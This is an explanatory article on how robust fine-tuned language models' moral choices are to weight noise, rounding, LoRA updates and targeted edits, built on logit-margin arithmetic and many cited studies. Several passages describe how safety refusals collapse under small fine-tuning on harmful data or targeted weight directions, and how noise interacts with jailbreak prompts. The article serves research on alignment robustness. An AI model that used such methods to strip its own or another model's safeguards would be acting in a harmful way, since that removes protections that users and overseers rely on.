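# Robustness of moral behaviour in fine-tuned language models: why small weight changes may leave ethical outputs unchanged

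## What is being tested: moral choices, weights and interventions

A language model's moral behaviour is robust to the degree that its answers to moral questions stay the same when someone slightly alters the model or its internal workings. "Moral behaviour" means the choices or verdicts a model gives when moral considerations bear on the answer. The term does not imply that the model holds values. Much of the research concerns fine-tuned models, which developers train first on a very large body of text and then on a narrower set of examples or rewards.

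A model trained to make certain moral choices often keeps making them after researchers add a little noise to its weights, round them off, or swap one of its parts for the same part of a related model. But two models with almost the same weights can make opposite choices. In *Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?*, Ji (2026) trained twelve networks, each small enough to inspect completely, to recommend one of two community workshops. All twelve learned to keep a promise to a small group even when the other workshop would help more people. Ji then overwrote a single column of 48 weights in each network. On test cases where promise and benefit conflicted, the rate at which the networks chose the larger group rose from 0% to 100%. Random changes of the same overall size to the same column gave a rate of 0.28%.

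These are purpose-built classifiers with one small hidden layer, so we can't infer from the result how easy it would be to find such an edit in a large language model. But the result does show that the size of a weight change alone doesn't determine its effect on choices.

### From weights to an answer

A language model is a long calculation, and its weights are the adjustable numbers in it, arranged in matrices. Most open models in this literature have between one billion and fourteen billion weights. Text enters the model as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, also called an MLP, processes each token's vector separately. The units of the MLP are called neurons.

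Each layer adds its results to the vector it received. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, write the step as

h(l) = h(l−1) + Attn(l) + MLP(l)

where h(l) is the vector at one token position after layer l. This running vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads it and adds to it, so the contribution of any one head is one term in a long sum.

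After the last layer, the model rescales the final vector and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix. This gives a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Researchers can also apply the unembedding step to the vector at an earlier layer to see which answer scores highest there. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes this technique, which is usually called the logit lens.

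Suppose a dilemma has two permitted answers, A and B. The logit margin, m, is the logit of A minus the logit of B. If only those two answers count, the probability of A is 1/(1 + e^(−m)). A margin of 2 gives A a probability of about 88%, and a margin of 0.2 gives it about 55%. Recording only the higher-scoring answer would produce "A" in both cases. An intervention could therefore remove most of a model's preference for A without causing a flip, which is a change in the selected answer.

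The two answers can be words instead of letters. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) gave 14 open models unfinished sentences such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" and measured the probabilities of the next word. Their score is the total probability of 14 approving words, such as "justified" and "acceptable", minus that of 14 disapproving ones. It can show changes in the strength of a model's judgement that recording only its chosen answer would miss.

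### Fine-tuning and LoRA

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with the answers they want and adjust the weights to make those answers more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, a rule or another model gives each one a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded responses more likely. The reward can encode a moral rule directly, for instance by penalising the model for betraying a partner who has just cooperated.

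Either kind of training can change every weight. That is expensive, and many of the fine-tuned models in this field use a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced. It freezes each original weight matrix W and learns an addition to it:

W' = W + BA

Suppose W has 4096 rows and 4096 columns, for a total of 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 8, B has 4096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4096 columns. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of trained values as the rank times the total number of inputs and outputs. Here that is 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536, or about 0.4% of the full matrix.

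The rank is the number of independent directions in which the change can act. A compresses an incoming vector of 4096 numbers into eight, and B expands those eight back to 4096. Any part of the input that A discards cannot affect the output of BA. The rank doesn't limit how many weights change, so training the few values in A and B can still shift all 16.8 million entries of W.

### How researchers measure moral behaviour

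In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one have the model give a verdict on a case. Sixty-six use a fixed set of cases, 37 use artificial dilemmas such as trolley problems, and only two put the model in an interactive setting.

The forced choice is the simplest format, but a model's answer can depend on how the options are labelled. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed the models' judgements, and concluded that earlier findings about those judgements did not hold up. To guard against such effects, Ji presented every scenario twice, with the options swapped, and counted a choice only if the network picked the same workshop both times. A network that always answered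 "A" would pick the larger group in half of all presentations but score zero. The figures of 100% and 0.28% above use this count. The random edits cut the share of cases in which the network picked the same workshop in both orders from 100% to 84.7%, so part of their effect was to make the networks erratic.

Benchmarks collect many such verdicts and score them against human labels. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) uses three common ones. In Moral Stories, the model reads a short narrative with two possible actions and chooses the morally preferable one. In ETHICS, it makes a yes-or-no judgement, for example on whether an excuse is reasonable. In Social Chemistry 101, it gives a rating on a five-point scale. On Moral Stories, GPT-5 scored 98.8%, Llama-3.3-70B 74.8% and Qwen2.5-72B 49.9%, which is about what guessing would give.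 A score near chance is a poor basis for any claim of robustness, because a disturbance could flip half the answers at random without changing the accuracy. Even for a good model, flips toward and away from the human label can cancel out, so a robustness test has to compare answers item by item.

Researchers can also use games to test a model by its moves rather than its verdicts. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players can cooperate or defect. A player always scores higher by defecting, but both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes using supervised fine-tuning to make two agents from the same model, GPT-4o, one "rational" and one "moral". The two behaved differently across three economic games, though both sometimes made moves that did not fit the beliefs they had stated about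 the other player.

Free-text advice is closest to ordinary use but hardest to score, because a person or another model has to judge each reply. A LessWrong forum post, *function vectors as a model diffing tool*, compares a model with a LoRA version trained on bad medical advice. The original model gave safe answers to 30 of 36 new medical questions, and the fine-tuned version gave safe answers to 3. This is a large change in behaviour, but giving safe medical advice is quite different from choosing between competing moral considerations.

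A verdict in any of these formats does not show how the model reached it. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham (UAB), a 2026 paper in *Nature* gives this kind of reason for arguing that current tests do not prove moral competence. UAB researcher May wrote the paper with colleagues at Google DeepMind and other universities.

### Moral choice and refusal

*Decoded but Unused* (2026), a study of how framing affects moral dilemmas, notes that research on the internal mechanisms of language models has mostly dealt with behaviours other than moral choice. Much of that work concerns whether a model refuses a harmful request. Refusals are easy to count, and Zhao and colleagues did so in the usual way, by searching each reply for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot".

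Whether a model refuses a request is an unreliable guide to its moral judgement. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) used a language model to help write 1,290 requests. Most asked for help getting around a rule that a reasonable person would call unjust, absurd or illegitimate, or that the user had good reason to break. One example is a housing rule that discriminates by family status. Across 18 model configurations, the models refused 75.4% of the requests for help evading such rules. In 57.5% of cases, they engaged with the reason that undermined the rule. The text of the replies therefore often suggests that these models could tell a good rule from a bad one, although their refusals alone would suggest that they could not.

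The split also appears inside the models. In three open models of seven to eight billion parameters, Zhao and colleagues found one direction in the residual stream that tracks whether a request is harmful and another that tracks whether the model will refuse. To separate the two, they appended to harmless requests a question about whether the request could cause harm. Pushing the residual stream along the harmfulness direction moved the answer towards yes. Pushing it along the refusal direction still tended to produce "No", which is the right answer to the question but also how a refusal might begin. Further training the models to accept harmful instructions had little effect on the harmfulness signal. A weight change can therefore overturn refusal while barely changing the model's internal classification of the request, so evidence that refusal is fragile does not by itself show that moral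 judgement is fragile.

### The interventions

Researchers disturb a model in several ways, and the phrase "small change" covers all of them.

| Intervention | What the researcher does | Stored weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weight noise | Adds small random numbers to the weights | Change |
| Rounding (quantisation) | Stores each weight with fewer digits | Change |
| Targeted edit | Alters selected weights in a selected direction | Change |
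| Further training | Fine-tunes again on new examples or rewards | Change |
| Activation patching | Replaces an internal signal in one run with the signal from another run | Stay the same |
| Ablation | Sets a component's output to zero or to an average | Stay the same |
| Changed prompt | Rewords the case, reorders the options or assigns a persona | Stay the same |

A targeted edit is designed to change moral behaviour, unlike noise or rounding. Researchers test whether the edit works because of its direction or merely because of its size by comparing it with an equal-norm random control, a random change whose squared entries add up to the same total. Ji's 0.28% came from such a control.

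Tests that change the prompt also need a baseline, because many models give different answers to the same text on different runs. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) covers four models, 2,939 everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum and nearly 30,000 altered versions of them. Verdicts changed mainly on conflicts where a model had already given different verdicts across repeated runs of the original. The meaning of "robustness" also varies between studies. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025), it means how consistently a model answers a moral questionnaire while playing one persona, measured by repeated sampling without changing the model.

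For activation patching, Liga and colleagues use pairs of phrases such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground". They run the model on the first phrase and save the output of every attention head. Then they run it on the second phrase, but replace one head's output with its saved output and let the rest of the calculation proceed. If the verdict on mocking becomes more favourable, that head carried some of the difference between the two cases. They repeat this for each head. Ablation is a related method that removes a head's contribution instead of replacing it.

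In cross-model patching, the prompt stays the same and the saved signal comes from a related model. Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) used this method in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* to study the Knobe effect, the human tendency to call a harmful side effect intentional more readily than a helpful one. They patched signals from pretrained models into fine-tuned versions of the same models and traced the bias to a specific set of layers in three open models.

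Patching and ablation change the signals in a single run but leave the model's weights unchanged. In Ji's network, the first layer adds a contribution from the workshop descriptions to a contribution from the question. The weight edit gave the question "Which option should the group choose?" the contribution that belonged to "Which option helps more people?" An experimenter could paste that same contribution into one run of the unedited network and get the same answer. On the next prompt, the unedited network would again choose the option that keeps the promise, while the edited one would still choose the larger group.

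If a model's answer stays the same after weight noise, that is evidence that models with slightly different weights make the same choice, at least in the directions the noise sampled. If the answer stays the same after a patch, that is evidence that changing the signal in one component was not enough to reverse the choice on that prompt when the rest of the model was left unpatched. Neither result implies the other, because noise changes thousands of components slightly, while a patch may replace the whole output of one.

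## How a weight change reaches a moral choice

In a forced choice between two answers, a weight change reverses the model's answer only if it pushes the logit margin past zero. Whether it does depends on how large the margin was and how far the change moves it.

### From the weights to the margin

Write θ for all of a model's weights in one long list, and let m again be the logit margin between answers A and B on one dilemma. The gradient of m, written ∇m, is a list of the same length. Each entry is the rate at which the margin rises as one weight rises. If an experimenter changes the weights by a small amount Δθ, the margin moves by about

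Δm ≈ ∇m · Δθ

The dot means that we multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. This is a first-order, or linear, approximation, because it treats the gradient as constant while the weights move. If the model prefers A, m is positive, and the answer flips only if

Δm < −m

A shift towards A can't flip the answer. A shift towards B flips it only if it is larger than the existing margin.

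We can follow the same calculation through a single weight matrix. Suppose W multiplies an incoming vector x, and an experimenter adds ΔW to it. The output of the matrix changes by ΔW x. Later layers turn this into a change in the final vector, and the unembedding step turns that into a change in the logits. *FLIP* (2026), which concerns models that take images as well as text, gives the mathematics of both steps. At the final vector, the margin moves by the dot product of the change with the difference between the two answers' output vectors. A change in an earlier layer first passes through the Jacobian of the remaining layers, a table of the rates at which each logit responds to each number in that layer's output. If g lists the rates at which the margin responds to the output of W, then

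Δm ≈ g · (ΔW x)

A prompt with many tokens has one such term for each position. A weight change can therefore leave a moral choice unchanged because ΔW x is close to zero, which happens when the prompt produces little signal in the directions that ΔW acts on. The choice can also stay the same because ΔW x is perpendicular to g, in which case the vector inside the model changes but the preference between A and B does not.

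### Why noise flips close calls

Suppose an experimenter adds an independent random number, with mean zero and standard deviation s, to every weight. Δm is then a sum of billions of small terms, some positive and some negative. Most of them cancel. The remainder has a standard deviation of σ = s‖∇m‖, where ‖∇m‖ is the length of the gradient (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). If the shifts follow a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution, the chance of a flip is

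P(flip) = Φ(−m/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard Gaussian distribution that lies below z. With σ = 0.5, the formula gives these values:

| Margin before the noise | Probability of the preferred answer | Chance that the noise flips it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 57% | 27% |
| 1 | 73% | 2.3% |
| 1.5 | 82% | 0.13% |
| 4 | 98% | Less than one in a quadrillion |

The noise would have to produce a shift of eight standard deviations to flip a margin of 4, but only 0.6 standard deviations to flip a margin of 0.3.

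If an edit lowers the margin from 4 to 1.5, the probability of the preferred answer falls from 98% to 82%, and the model still selects it. But noise that would practically never have flipped the original answer now flips it about once in 740 trials. *HiFA4* (2026) reports that directly rounding the attention calculation to four bits similarly narrowed the gap between the top two logits, even on questions the model answered correctly both before and after. The questions tested factual accuracy and common sense, not moral judgement.

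The number of flips across a set of dilemmas depends on how many are close. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, approximates the flip rate as the density of margins near zero, times the average size of the shift, divided by two because only a shift towards the other answer can flip a choice. Suppose 10% of a benchmark's dilemmas have margins spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the rest have larger ones. Noise with σ = 0.5 shifts margins by 0.4 on average, so it flips about 0.1 × 0.4 / 2 = 2% of the dilemmas. A model could thus keep 98% of its moral verdicts under noise because most of its margins are large, without any mechanism that specifically protects moral training.

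The best tests of the formula come from outside ethics. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, rounded the weights of eight reward models to four bits. A reward model scores responses so that developers can choose between them. In all 30 combinations of model and rounding method, at least 89% of the flips occurred where the original margin was below 2σ, and the formula predicted somewhat too many flips. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) covers two language models that fill in several tokens at once. Of their choices with a margin below 0.1, 47% flipped in one model and 51% in the other, close to the 50% expected by chance.

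Shewale and colleagues also tested the formula on three language models that compare two responses and answer "A" or "B", as a forced-choice moral test requires. It did worse on these models. Some choices flipped at margins of 3σ to 5σ, where a Gaussian distribution implies almost no flips. In the worst case, the formula predicted that 23.6% of choices would flip, but 37.6% did. The one-in-a-quadrillion figure above therefore depends heavily on the Gaussian assumption. For a real model, it would be safer to say that choices with large margins flip much less often than choices with small ones.

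### Why nearly identical weights can give opposite answers

Random noise has no relation to the gradient, so its effects on the margin mostly cancel. If a change follows the gradient, its effects all shift the margin in the same direction. Noise of standard deviation s on d weights has a total length of about s√d. A change of that length directly against the gradient would reduce the margin by s√d‖∇m‖, or √d times the typical shift from noise. For a model with seven billion weights, √d is about 84,000. The linear approximation would fail long before the margin moved that far, but a much shorter change can still outweigh the noise. If noise typically shifts a margin by 0.5, a change against the gradient about one ten-thousandth as long can reduce it by about 4.

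Common measures of similarity between models do not pick up this difference. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two lists of weights divided by the product of their lengths, and it equals 1 if the lists point in exactly the same direction. Suppose ΔW is perpendicular to W and has e times its length. The dot product of W with W + ΔW is then ‖W‖². By Pythagoras, the length of W + ΔW is ‖W‖√(1 + e²). So

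cosine similarity = ‖W‖² / (‖W‖ × ‖W‖√(1 + e²)) = 1/√(1 + e²)

When a weight change is perpendicular to the original weights and 1% of their length, the cosine similarity between the original and changed weights is 0.99995. For a 10% change, it is 0.995. Every perpendicular change of the same length gives the same similarity, whether or not it changes any of the model's choices.

An idealised matrix shows how much the direction can matter. Let W be a 4096 × 4096 matrix of independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation a.

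- The overall size of W, called its Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This is about 4096a.
- Take an input x of length 1. Each entry of Wx has a standard deviation of a, and there are 4096 entries, so the output has a length of about √4096 × a = 64a.
- A change with 1% of the overall size of W has a Frobenius norm of 40.96a.
- Spread this change over the matrix as noise, and each entry of ΔW has a standard deviation of 0.01a. By the same reasoning as for W, the output moves by about 0.64a, which is 1% of 64a.
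- Now put the whole change into one rank-one matrix, ΔW = 40.96a × uvᵀ, where u and v are vectors of length 1. This matrix multiplies the part of the input that lies along v by 40.96a and adds the result to the output along u. If the input lies exactly along v, the output moves by 40.96a, which is 64% of 64a.

For an input x unrelated to v, the dot product of v and x is typically about 1/64, so the rank-one change moves the output by about 1%, as noise does. The Frobenius norm of the change fixes its average effect over random inputs, while its direction determines which inputs it affects most. For a square matrix with n columns, the effect on an input aligned with v is e√n, which increases with model width.

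Training tends to produce aligned changes. Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023) show in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* that, in a simple network, one training step on one example changes each matrix by a rank-one amount whose input direction is exactly the vector that matrix received for that example. At one token position, the gradient of the margin m with respect to W is also a rank-one matrix, gxᵀ. A step on many examples adds up many such matrices, but the total can remain concentrated in a few directions. In image-classification networks with hidden layers 300 units wide, Yang and colleagues found that the effective number of directions in an update stayed below ten even for large batches. They also calculated that in a square matrix of width n, an update large enough to change the layer's output substantially can have entries about √n times smaller than the original weights.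 Someone who compares two wide models weight by weight may therefore conclude that almost nothing has changed.

Trained matrices differ from the idealised one. In *Diffract*, Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026) examined the open OLMo 2 models using singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into pairs of input and output directions and gives the factor (the singular value) by which the matrix scales each input direction. At the start of training, the factors followed the distribution expected of a random matrix. The attention matrices had developed a long tail of large factors after 20 billion tokens, and outliers and several narrow peaks after 100 billion. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) also separates attention weights into a random-like bulk and a set of outliers, but describes the dividing line as approximate because trained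 weights aren't Gaussian.

The 64% figure would therefore vary with the input in a real model. The same rank-one change would be a smaller percentage of the output along an outlier direction, where the original output is already large, and could exceed the original output along a direction that the matrix nearly suppresses. These percentages describe the output of one matrix, which is usually only part of what a layer adds to the residual stream, so the percentage change in the stream would normally be smaller.

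The singular values can also stay the same while behaviour changes. Borodin and colleagues trained OLMo 2 models further on mathematics, code, instructions and ordinary text. This left the singular values almost unchanged and mainly rotated the corresponding directions. Putting the original singular values back into a further-trained model did not change its performance.

### Flat and steep directions

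A direction in parameter space is flat for a given measure of behaviour if moving the weights along it barely changes that measure, and steep if a short move changes it a lot. In the linear account, the margin on a single dilemma has one steep direction, the gradient, and every direction perpendicular to it is flat. A thousand dilemmas have at most a thousand independent gradients, so a model with seven billion weights has at least 6,999,999,000 independent directions that leave all thousand margins unchanged to first order. A random change lies almost entirely in those directions, but the small part outside them can still reverse a choice with a narrow margin.

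Most research on flatness concerns the loss, the average penalty for wrong predictions that training tries to minimise. At a minimum the gradient of the loss is zero, so how steeply the loss rises nearby depends on its curvature, which is described by a matrix of second derivatives called the Hessian. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) explains that the Hessian's large eigenvalues correspond to steep directions and its small ones to flat directions. It also notes that most existing studies have used networks of only about ten million weights.

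A flat loss doesn't guarantee stable verdicts. *Jacobian-guided Noise Injection for Quantization Robustness in Large Language Models* (2026) calculates the expected loss under zero-mean noise in the logits. First-order effects average out, leaving half the noise variance multiplied by the sum of the curvatures. But any one perturbed model has a single draw of the noise, which moves each margin up or down. Its verdicts on several close dilemmas can therefore flip even when the average loss barely changes.

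Models of practical size have both flat and steep directions. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) moved the weights of three open models of about eight billion parameters by equal distances in different directions. They measured general knowledge, mathematics, coding and the refusal of harmful requests. Along random directions, the scores stayed level up to a certain distance and then collapsed, a shape they call a basin. Along the worst direction an optimiser could find, every score collapsed within a very short distance.

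Fine-tuning directions fell between these extremes. When Chen and colleagues moved Qwen2.5-7B towards a version fine-tuned on data similar to its original training data, the effect resembled that of a random direction. When they moved it in the direction learned from ten training steps on harmful examples, refusal collapsed quickly while the other scores held up. Moving the weights in a single direction can therefore change one behaviour quickly while having little effect on others. The experiment measured refusal rather than moral choices, so it leaves open how quickly the same directions would change those choices.

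The basin floor looks level partly because Chen and colleagues scored answers as right or wrong. When they used benchmarks based on probabilities instead, the curves became smooth. This fits the margin account, in which preferences can weaken throughout but an answer changes only when its margin runs out. The researchers argue that thresholds aren't the whole explanation, because models inside a basin often wrote different sentences and still reached the correct answer. They also tested random directions of weight change and, for Qwen2.5-7B at one noise level, concluded with 99% confidence that more than 90% of directions left the refusal score intact. Rare steep directions could still exist, since random sampling would almost never find them.

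Steep directions may involve only a small part of the model. In *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) ranked neurons by how closely their output directions matched an internal signal that separates safe from unsafe responses. Disturbing only the top-ranked neurons, fewer than 0.5% of the total, accounted for over 80% of the worst-case rise in the safety-training loss. Disturbing the same number of randomly chosen neurons contributed much less. This evidence also concerns safety training rather than moral choice.

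Some research suggests that small weight changes often do affect a trained model's behaviour. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that in large, well-trained models, many random weight changes produce versions that do better on particular tasks. Picking the best versions and letting them vote gave results competitive with standard reinforcement-learning methods. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gains but dispute the explanation. They left the weights alone and added a random bias to the output logits, which did as well or better on most reasoning tasks. They attribute the gains to varied outputs, selection and voting. On this reading, random weight changes do alter answers, but the differences needn't come from specialised skills hidden in nearby weights.

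### Redundant weights and singular learning theory

Some weight changes, including large ones, leave the model's entire function unchanged. Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, deals with singular models, in which different weight settings can produce the same function. No amount of data could distinguish between those settings. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) lists symmetries, redundant parameters and rescalings that cancel as the usual causes in neural networks.

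Some changes to a LoRA adapter's weights have no effect on the model's outputs, because only the product BA affects the model. If we double every number in B and halve every number in A, BA stays the same. More generally, for a rank-8 adapter we can replace B with BR and A with R⁻¹A without changing BA, where R is any invertible 8 by 8 matrix. R contains 64 numbers, so at least 64 of the adapter's 65,536 dimensions have no effect on the model's answer to any prompt.

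The theory measures redundancy by volume. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. In a regular model, which has no such redundancy, the loss rises with the square of the distance from the minimum. These settings therefore fill a region whose width is proportional to √ε in each of d dimensions, so V(ε) is proportional to ε^(d/2). In a singular model, the exponent is smaller and is called the local learning coefficient, λ (the full formula can also include a logarithmic factor). If d is 10, λ is 2 and ε is 0.01, then, ignoring constants, the volume is 0.01⁵ (one ten-billionth) for the regular model and 0.01² (one ten-thousandth) for the singular model, so a random change to the weights is far more likely to leave the singular model's loss nearly unchanged.

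In the simplest cases, λ is half the number of independent directions that change the loss. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) describes a small network in which a transition that constrained three more parameters raised λ by 3/2. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) therefore uses 2λ as an "effective parameter count".

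The amount of redundancy can depend on the size of the disturbance. The same paper gives the example of a single weight w with loss c²w² + w⁴, where c is small. If c is 0.1, the squared term dominates while w is well below 0.1, and λ is 1/2. For larger values of w the fourth-power term dominates, and the loss behaves as if λ were 1/4. Rounding and noise have a definite size, so the value of λ at that size matters more for robustness than its value for infinitely small changes.

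To estimate λ, researchers sample weight settings near a trained model and measure how much the loss rises on average. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) applies such an estimate to transformers. But *Patterning* (2026) points out that changing the data distribution changes the coefficient, even at the same weights. A region that is flat for general text might therefore be steep for dilemmas about keeping promises, which make up very little of that text. λ also describes how much of the surrounding volume preserves the loss, not the distance to the nearest weight setting that reverses a particular verdict.

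### Where the linear account fails

A choice between two answers flips when the margin between them crosses zero, regardless of the size of the weight change. The linear account can mispredict how far the margin will move.

Coarser rounding makes the prediction less accurate. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) compares the margins of a small decision-making model before and after rounding. At eight bits per weight, each new margin was almost exactly the old one minus 0.02. At three bits, margins fell by about 1.2 on average, and the old margins accounted for only 39% of the variation in the new ones. The fitted line still predicted the overall flip rate to within 1.3 percentage points, so the number of flips can be forecast even when the forecast for any single decision is poor. Unlike the symmetrical noise assumed earlier, this loss of margin consistently pushes against the original answer.

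Felicio tested 802 altered copies of 19 open models to find where the approximation fails. The alterations included rounding, added noise and the removal of weights or layers, and most of them shifted the logits much as unstructured noise would. In the rounding tests, the approximation held down to about three bits per weight. At two bits, between 94% and 100% of next-token choices changed. Felicio warns that adapters and fine-tuning may shift the logits differently from noise and must be checked separately. This warning applies directly to models fine-tuned on moral choices, because their training is meant to shift particular margins in a particular direction.

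Depth is another source of error. If a layer's weights change by ΔW and an earlier change has already altered its input by Δx, the new output is

(W + ΔW)(x + Δx) = Wx + WΔx + ΔWx + ΔWΔx

The linear account drops the last term. The resulting error is small if both changes are small, but it compounds over many layers. Suppose each of 32 layers in a chain is altered to amplify its signal by an extra 1%. The linear account predicts a final signal 1.32 times as large as before, and the true figure is 1.37. With an extra 10% per layer, the linear prediction is 4.2 times and the true figure is 21. Real transformers add each layer's output to the residual stream and repeatedly rescale it, so they won't follow this arithmetic exactly. But their nonlinear steps make the gradient change as the signal changes, which the linear account also ignores.

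The margin between two answers may also not reveal when a third token has overtaken both. Felicio found that, as the disturbance grows, these cases increase faster than ordinary flips. In a moral test, the third token might begin a refusal or a long explanation. The margin between A and B could still favour A even though the model no longer gives either answer.

Long answers raise a further difficulty because each token depends on the ones before it. If each token has a 0.5% chance of changing, a 200-token answer has a 63% chance of containing at least one change. After the first change, the original and altered models are continuing different texts, so a gradient calculated on the original text no longer applies.

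This happens even when only the number format differs. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran six models of one to seven billion parameters in two 16-bit formats, always choosing the highest-scoring token. Between 49% and 100% of prompts produced different text, depending on the model and task. For one small model on mathematics problems, the median margin at the token where the texts split was about 0.00001, compared with 5.9 at matching points in answers that stayed the same. Numerical error had built up to a similar degree in both groups, so its size didn't predict which answers would change.

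Different wording often leads to the same result. On coding problems, Du and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-3B produced identical text in the two formats for only 26.2% of prompts, yet the two programs either both passed or both failed in 97.6% of cases. On mathematics problems, however, switching formats changed whether the model's final answer was correct for 19% of prompts. A model that reasons for several paragraphs before giving a moral verdict could likewise reach a different verdict because of a near-tie between possible next words early in the text, even if its margin at the final word of the original answer was large.

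## What weight noise and rounding do in practice

Noise and rounding change a model's weights without targeting any particular behaviour. If the margin account is right, they should flip close decisions first and change strong preferences only when the disturbance is large. Experiments on trained models broadly fit this prediction, but most of them count refusals of harmful requests rather than moral choices, and their results appear to conflict on how much disturbance a model can tolerate.

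### Stating the size of the noise

Additive noise changes each weight w to w + n, where n is a random number with the same standard deviation for every weight. Multiplicative noise changes w to w(1 + n), so large weights move further than small ones and a weight of zero stays at zero.

Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues added multiplicative noise to a model that names pictures, to see whether its errors resembled those of people with a language disorder (*Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, 2026). They disturbed each of the 40 layers separately, varied the share of affected units from 10% to 100%, and set the standard deviation of the noise factor n between 1.1 and 2. Even 1.1 makes the noise larger than the weights it disturbs, yet the mildest settings lowered the share of correct names by only 5 to 10 percentage points.

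Chen and colleagues concluded that most random directions leave refusal intact in Qwen2.5-7B after adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the weights. Weights in models of this width are typically only a few hundredths in magnitude, so the noise was a substantial fraction of a typical weight.

A fixed noise level can give a misleading measure of robustness even within one model. An attention head multiplies its input by a value matrix and then by an output matrix. If we multiply the value matrix by 10 and divide the output matrix by 10, the head's output stays the same. But noise added to the output matrix now acts on a signal ten times as large, so the same noise changes the head's output ten times as much.

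Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, deal with this by scaling the noise to each layer. They draw a random direction d and stretch or shrink its part in layer i until it is as long as that layer's weights, θᵢ:

d̂ᵢ = (dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖) × ‖θᵢ‖

They then test models with weights θ + αd̂. At α = 0.1, the noise vector added to each layer is 10% as long as that layer's weight vector. Even at α = 0.5, the original and disturbed weights have a cosine similarity of about 0.89.

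We can put rounding on roughly the same scale. Suppose a layer's weights follow a bell curve with standard deviation a, and a four-bit format spaces its 16 permitted values evenly from −3a to 3a. Neighbouring values are 6a/15 = 0.4a apart. Ignoring the few weights outside that range, the rounding errors are spread evenly between −0.2a and 0.2a, so their standard deviation is 0.4a/√12, or about 0.12a. Four-bit rounding is therefore about as large as noise with α = 0.12. For eight bits the figure is about 0.007. These figures are rough, because practical methods choose the permitted values to suit the weights better. Rounding the same model in the same way gives the same errors each time, whereas an experimenter can draw fresh noise and average the results.

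### The safety basin

Peng and colleagues tested four open chat models of seven to eight billion parameters: Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna. They altered the models' weights by varying amounts, gave each altered version the first 80 requests from AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions, and counted the replies that contained no stock refusal phrase. The models kept refusing while their weights stayed close to the originals, a region the researchers named the "safety basin". Beyond a certain distance, refusal collapsed so abruptly that they compare the change to a step function.

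The models still wrote fluent text after they had stopped refusing, so a loss of language ability doesn't fully explain the collapse in refusals. Larger models had wider basins. The models broke down completely once the norm of the noise exceeded half the norm of each layer's weights.

*AsFT* (2025) defines the basin as the set of distances along two random directions at which the rate of harmful compliance stays below a chosen threshold. Its size therefore depends on the threshold, the requests and how replies are judged. The definition covers only random directions, which are mostly harmless because they barely overlap with the gradients that matter.

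The basin also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. Peng and colleagues score the basin by subtracting the percentage of harmful compliance from 100 and averaging the result over noise levels up to α = 0.5 in either direction. Llama-2-7B-chat scored 85.3 with its default system prompt and 80.7 without one. For an early version of Mistral-7B, removing the prompt cut the score from 74.1 to 20.8. Each model had the same weights with and without the prompt, so the stability of its refusals does not depend on its weights alone. The score measures the basin's average depth, and Peng and colleagues left a measure of its width to future work.

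Noise had a different effect on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Peng and colleagues tried six jailbreak prompts on Llama-2. Four worked on the original model, but slightly disturbed versions resisted some of them. An attacker who tunes a prompt against one exact set of weights may push the model only just past the point of complying, so a little noise can push it back. Six prompts are a very small sample, but they show that noise can make a model refuse more as well as less.

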